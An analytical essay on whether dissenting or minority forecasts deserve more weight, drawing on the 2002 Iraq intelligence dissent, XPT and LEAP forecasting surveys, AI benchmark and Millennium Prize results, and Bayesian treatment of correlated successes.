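In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), one of the smallest agencies, dissented. INR's analysts believed Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to acquire the means to build them. But they considered the evidence for a full programme "inadequate to support such a judgment". After the 2003 invasion, American-led inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991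 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

The majority relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, and INR's analysts accepted that view. Other evidence still led the Department of Energy to agree with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. INR's analysts could reach a different conclusion without a secret source because they trusted the people who knew most about centrifuges and demanded more proof before inferring a programme from the remaining evidence.

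INR's judgement wasn't better on everything. Its analysts shared the majority's mistaken view that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Even on nuclear weapons, the "limited effort" they described was probably more than Iraq was making.

People studied this dissent so closely because the majority had failed, so it is weak evidence that governments should listen to dissenters. When most people say yes and the answer turns out to be no, anyone who said no looks wise, whatever their reasons. Other dissenters have been further from the truth than a mistaken majority. Around 1960, US Air Force intelligence repeatedly objected that joint estimates of the Soviet Union's long-range missiles were too low. Satellite photographs then showed that even the joint estimates were far too high.

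#### Counting the dissents that failed

To judge an agency's dissents, an observer would need to know about all of them. Here are two invented histories of an agency that took part in 200 joint estimates, 20 of which turned out to be wrong.

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong, agency dissented | 12 | 12 |
| Majority wrong, agency agreed | 8 | 8 |
| Majority right, agency dissented | 18 | 108 |
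| Majority right, agency agreed | 162 | 72 |
| Share of dissents that were right (percent) | 40 | 10 |

A book about the agency's 12 triumphs would be the same for both histories. In the first history, a dissent raises the chance that the majority is wrong from 10 to 40 percent, which would justify a careful review. In the second, the chance stays at 10 percent, so a reader of the estimates could safely ignore the dissent.

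People often leave out failures without noticing. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) reports that Denrell asked experts on "best practices" in business whether they had studied failed companies as well as successful ones. They said they hadn't, because they were interested in success. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* suggests that readers of such accounts don't simply correct for what is missing.

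Votes on expert advisory committees could be used to test whether dissents carry information. The US Food and Drug Administration consults panels of outside experts on new drugs and publishes how each member voted. A researcher could take every drug that a panel endorsed over twenty years and check whether regulators later withdrew a larger share of those that several members had voted against. If regulators had withdrawn 2 percent of the drugs with unanimous support and 8 percent of those with several dissenters, the dissents would have carried useful information, even though 92 percent of the drugs they opposed stayed on the market.

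A count of how often the minority was right would still be incomplete. If a panel votes against a drug and the agency rejects it, patients never take it, so nobody finds out whether the members who supported it were right. Similarly, if a government acts on a warning of disaster and nothing happens, the warning may be recorded as a false alarm even if acting on it prevented the disaster.

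## How minority forecasts about AI have fared

To find out whether dissenters about AI have tended to be right, an analyst needs forecasts recorded in advance, the full range of answers, and a known outcome. The analyst can then score outlying forecasts by the same rule as those near the middle, instead of picking a famous success and looking for someone who predicted it. Few AI forecasts met these conditions until recently, because the best-known surveys mostly asked about dates decades away.

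An early exception was a series of contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Participants forecast how well AI would do on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI experts and superforecasters both gave very little probability to scores as high as those AI reached. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting site, were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated the scores the most. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

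### Four AI results in the XPT

The 2022 XPT included 172 questions, and 38 of them had known answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters (percent) | Domain experts (percent) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 | 2.3 |
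| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 | 25 | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI. The experts had given these results an average probability of 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent, so the experts' forecasts were better but still not good.

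Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI experts' better forecasts may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm for their own subject.

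Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts beat the typical individual by roughly one standard deviation, as advocates of averaging would expect. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and bold forecasters usually do badly on such questions. The questions about AI benchmarks were unusual because bold forecasters did better on them.

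### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP published the spread of its experts' answers a year before the outcome, so it provides a better test of the boldest forecasters than figures for whole groups, which can't show how those forecasters did.

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous unsolved problems and offered $1 million for solving each. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one. In August and September of that year, LEAP asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* counts the answer as yes if the institute credibly reports that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI-assisted part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't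 have produced it without AI.

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts gave median probabilities of 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. These are close to what one would predict from the historical record alone. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 4 percent a year, and at that rate the chance of another solution by anyone would be about 9 percent by 2027, 19 percent by 2030 and 46 percent by 2040. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, but the median expert seems to have expected little from AI on these problems before 2030.

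AI Impacts had asked AI researchers a similar question in its surveys, but about when AI could feasibly solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the 2023 median as 27 years, or about 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median for the December 2024 survey as about 2054. The median probability in LEAP passes 50 percent in the late 2030s.

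The AI Impacts question asks when a task becomes feasible, which is no later than when someone first does it, so it should get earlier dates than the LEAP question. But it doesn't mention human partners, whose involvement LEAP allowed, so it could also get later dates. The LEAP experts had also seen AI reach the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad a few weeks before they answered. Whatever the reason for the gap, neither median was close to 2026.

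#### The outcome

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. In these equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the project began. Another model then took 17 hours to put it into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

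Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced similar breakdowns using forces that weren't smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions. Their work matters for credit but less for the forecast, because LEAP's question counts a solution found by AI whatever earlier work it built on.

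Scientific American suggested that some mathematicians might see the outside force as a loophole, since many experts had imagined the problem without one. The official problem allows a smooth force, so the result settles it. The forecast no longer depends on that dispute. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems, on November 20 with unreleased Claude models.

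LEAP's question could still formally resolve as no for 2027, because it depends on what the Clay Mathematics Institute reports. The institute must wait at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize, and many forecasters who gave low probabilities cited this delay as a reason the early dates were almost impossible. The institute could report that AI has found a solution before it awards a prize, but it might wait. Anyone whose forecast was low only because of the delay was predicting the institute's procedures and wasn't necessarily wrong about AI.

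#### Scoring the tail

The Brier score is the squared distance between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table gives the score for four positions in the LEAP distribution, counting the problem as solved.

| Position among experts | Chance by 2027 (percent) | Chance by 2030 (percent) | Score for 2030 | Score for 2030 if AI had failed |
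|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter ends | 3 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Median | 10 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Highest quarter begins | 20 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Highest tenth begins | 44.5 | 65.4 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

The tenth of experts who gave the highest probabilities clearly did best, but they had also taken the largest risk. If the true chance had been 20 percent, a forecast of 65.4 percent would have had an expected score of 0.37, worse than the 0.16 for a forecast of 20 percent. One outcome can't show whether these experts judged the odds better or were too bold and got lucky.

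Hardly anyone expected the solution so soon. At most one expert in ten gave better than even odds for 2027, a date 15 months after the actual solution. Metaculus' question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) required an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the result after peer review. Before the proof, its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035 and put the chance of a date before 2030 at about one in four. On isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), which has no such conditions, 230 forecasters put the chance at 38 percent. In the summer of 2026, the forecasters Alexander described still gave a solution that year only a 5 percent chance.

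The experts' written reasons help somewhat to separate knowledge from luck. LEAP found that experts who gave high forecasts often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind. He had said that his company might be 12 to 18 months from solving a Millennium Prize problem, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes. The problem was right and the date was off by about two months, though a different company solved it. Many of these experts also argued that mathematics suits AI because its results can be checked, and that gradual improvements to existing language models, combined with tools such as Lean, would be enough.

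Low forecasters often replied that existing models only match patterns and that a solution would need a completely new design. One cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. Anyone on the panel could have read this public remark, but most evidently gave it little weight. The optimists' picture of how AI would improve was much closer to what happened, which is better evidence of judgement than the date alone.

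### Benchmarks and revenue

Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with results up to October 2026. He isn't neutral, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. But others recorded most of the forecasts he uses, and he includes his own wrong forecasts in the scoring.

| Measure | Typical forecast | Result |
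|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-style mathematics problems) | 75 percent by 2030 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Below 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 | About 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Work tasks assisted by AI | 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |
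| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 23 percent of experts had a central forecast that AI would score at least 90 percent on FrontierMath by 2030. They were right, and the other experts' forecasts were too low. But AI passed 90 percent more than three years before the date in the question, so even this minority may have underestimated the pace of progress. Todd certainly did, since he forecast 97 percent for 2030 but only 32 percent for the end of 2026.

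The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts expected AI to solve at least 60 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Todd reports a score already close to that at the end of 2025. He expected AI to complete 6-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, twice the length in the typical forecast, and in October he considered himself on track.

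Forecasters had underestimated progress on FrontierMath before. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey in which people predicted the best score as of the end of 2025. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, a year before that deadline, the model's score of 24 percent already exceeded the median forecast of those who had answered before the announcement.

Part of the problem is that scores on a hard test tend to follow an S-shaped curve, with slow gains near zero and much faster ones in the middle. Suppose the odds of solving a problem double every four months, starting from a score of 2 percent. After one year the score is 14 percent, after two years 57 percent and after three years 91 percent. Someone who expects the first year's gain of 12 points to repeat will forecast 26 percent for the second year. Todd admits to making this mistake. He also says that in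 early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that AI experts did better, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever a company leader expected within six months usually happened within six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, which was far outside the mainstream when it appeared, also did well, and events moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. But it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was about $65 billion.

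Forecasts of fast AI progress weren't right about everything. Todd expected $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, and thinks this may prove too high. Although he was in the minority who expected fast progress on a closely related question, he had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, less than the median expert did. He expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

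### What one success is worth

Suppose a fast camp gave an event a 50 percent chance and a slow camp gave it 10 percent, and the event happens. These are the actual boundaries of the highest and lowest quarters of LEAP's experts on a Millennium Prize solution by 2030. An observer who wasn't sure which camp had the better picture of AI should update by this rule:

new odds on the fast camp = old odds × P(event | fast camp is right) / P(event | slow camp is right)

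The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is 50/10, so the event favours the fast camp five to one. The observer's final confidence should depend on their initial confidence.

| Initial confidence in the fast camp (percent) | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83 | 36 |
| 20 | 56 | 12 |
| 5 | 21 | 3 |

Someone who began with 5 percent confidence in the fast camp should still think the slow camp is more likely to be right. Reasonable observers can therefore disagree about the fast camp even after seeing the same success.

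The update is also lopsided. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is 90/50, which favours the slow camp by only 1.8 to one. The imbalance is greater for less likely events. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, and nobody should change their mind much. The slow camp can only earn trust on such questions through many events that don't happen, which makes its successes easy to overlook.

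The rule assumes that each camp would have accepted the stated probability before the event. If an observer forms the camps afterwards by picking out the people who were right, the ratio will be large whatever happened.

### Several successes with one cause

Multiplying the odds from several benchmarks is correct only if, within each camp's view of the world, success on one benchmark tells you nothing about success on the others. Under that assumption, five benchmarks that each favour the fast camp five to one would together favour it 3,125 to one.

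Suppose instead that all five tests depend on whether one training method works. AI passes all five if it does and none if it doesn't. The fast camp gives the method a 50 percent chance of working, and the slow camp gives it 10 percent. The first pass therefore favours the fast camp five to one. After that, both camps know that the method works and expect the other four passes, so those provide no further evidence and the total stays at five to one.

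Real benchmarks fall somewhere in between. A second success should be weighed by the probability each camp would give it after learning of the first. If the slow camp would then say 60 percent and the fast camp 75, the second success multiplies the ratio by only 1.25, for a total of 6.25 to one instead of 25 to one. In the XPT, multiplying the ratios for the four AI results would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to one. If all four results had the same cause, together they would count for about as much as one result, or between two and four to one. The true ratio is probably nearer the lower end, because the same few language models produced most of these results.

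The later results probably also share a common cause. MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium Prize problems all involve mathematics or programming, where a computer can often check an answer. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, and a method that improves results on one tends to improve results on the rest. Forecasters' mistakes have common causes too. Someone who extends S-shaped curves in straight lines will forecast too low on every benchmark at about the same stage, so counting each miss separately would count the same mistake several times.

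The choice of questions also affects how minority forecasts fare. Researchers tend to build benchmarks from tasks that AI can't yet do but might soon, so questions about benchmarks give forecasters who expect fast progress many chances to be right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which about half the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and notes that the survey's topics reflect something like the *AI 2027* view of the future. A survey written by people who expect little from AI might have asked more about robots, hospitals and productivity statistics.

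This also complicates the search for the best forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute says in its report on AI research that it hopes to identify the people who were most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other topics. If the outcomes share a cause, a ranking by accuracy will largely be a ranking by optimism about AI. Someone who knew nothing but always gave the highest number would rank near the top. The institute could reduce this problem by including questions on which AI fell short of expectations, if it can find enough of them.

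### Forecasts that came too early

Minorities who expected fast progress have also been badly wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. By 1985, no machine came close. In 1958, he and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did beat Garry Kasparov, but not until 1997, about four times as long as they had predicted.

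In 2016, the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the forecast as a failure because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. There was still a shortage of radiologists in 2025. This growth is better evidence about Hinton's advice and its economic assumptions than about how well software reads scans. Even if a program had matched radiologists on every image in 2021, hospitals could still have needed more of them to handle a growing number of scans and to do the rest of the job.

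The same site also graded three company leaders' forecasts for 2025 as failures. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. Of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026, the only success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The site deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions", so one in five isn't a general success rate for bold forecasts.

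Its verdicts are compatible with Todd's kinder judgement of similar people, because yes-or-no grading counts a forecast that comes true six months late as wrong, just like one that is off by decades. If events that leaders expect within six months usually take six to eighteen months, nearly all their forecasts will miss their deadlines, but someone who allowed for the delay would still have been better informed than someone who relied on the AI Impacts median of 2054.

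Forecasts that put an event too early are also easier to identify as wrong than those that put it too late. A prediction for 1985 has visibly failed by 1986, while one for 2054 looks safe until the event happens early, as it did in this case. A list of failed AI forecasts drawn up in 2024 would therefore have contained mostly optimistic ones. In July 2025, the critic Gary Marcus called former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's forecast of major AI advances in mathematics "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later, Marcus's judgement had proved wrong.

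#### The long minority of neural networks

Hinton was also part of the most famous minority in AI to be proved right. Neural networks, the technology behind today's systems, were out of favour for much of the field's history. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks can't compute some elementary functions, and most AI researchers spent the next decade or more on programs built from explicit rules and symbols. A small group kept working on networks with more layers and how to train them. In 2012, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years the rest of the field had taken up neural networks.

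This history is weaker evidence about minority forecasts than it appears. There seems to be no record of how many researchers in 1975 expected neural networks to win, how confident they were or when they expected it. Networks also needed far more data and computing power than anyone had then, so a researcher who expected success by 1985 would have been as wrong as Simon. People also retell this story because the minority turned out to be right, as they do with the dissent on Iraq.

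An expert's success in forecasting one subject doesn't automatically transfer to another. Hinton was right for decades about which technology would work, a subject he knew better than almost anyone, but four years after the contest he wrongly predicted its effect on a profession he didn't belong to.

### Economic effects and catastrophe

Forecasters who expected slow change have so far been right about the wider economy. Todd found no large effects of AI on GDP or employment by October 2026, as most forecasters had expected. He had expected this too, writing in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. A forecaster can therefore expect AI's abilities to improve quickly but its economic effects to come slowly.

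AI revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, but it was still too small to have much effect on national economic statistics. Even if all of the $100 billion had come from American customers, it would have been only about a third of 1 percent of annual US output.

Economists disagree mostly about the steps between a capability and its economic effect, such as how quickly companies adopt the technology. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is almost no evidence about those steps. It also matters that AI's greatest successes have come in tasks with checkable answers, since much paid work doesn't have them.

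*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) asked for the percentage change in the number of American jobs by January 2028 and January 2031 in three groups of occupations. One group includes software developers and lawyers, another electricians and welders, and the third nurses and waiters. Official employment statistics will determine the answers. Because LEAP asks the same people about many subjects, its researchers could then run a proper test by comparing the jobs forecasts of experts who expected an early Millennium Prize solution with everyone else's. If those experts do no better on jobs, that would be direct evidence that their advantage is limited to capabilities.

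Drawing conclusions about catastrophe takes more steps, and there is less evidence to rely on. In 2026, LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent if progress to 2030 is rapid and 2 percent if it is slow. Suppose an observer accepts both figures, starts with even odds on the two scenarios and then sees evidence that favours rapid progress five to one. Their probability of rapid progress rises from 50 to 83 percent, and their estimate of the risk rises from 6 to 8.7 percent. The increase in risk comes entirely from the higher probability of rapid progress. The evidence does not change the 10 and 2 percent figures, and opponents on AI risk disagree about those by much more than a factor of five.

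The XPT offers the only substantial check so far on the argument that good judgement is general, and that forecasters who expected fast AI progress should therefore be trusted more about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants who worried about extinction had been about as accurate at short-range forecasting as those who didn't.

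That result doesn't rule out a link for AI. The accuracy scores combine AI with climate, weapons and other subjects, so a poor forecast for the price of hydrogen could cancel out an AI expert's good forecast for the MATH benchmark. A score based on AI questions alone would be more relevant, but it would depend on a few closely related results, and whoever expected the fastest progress would score best.
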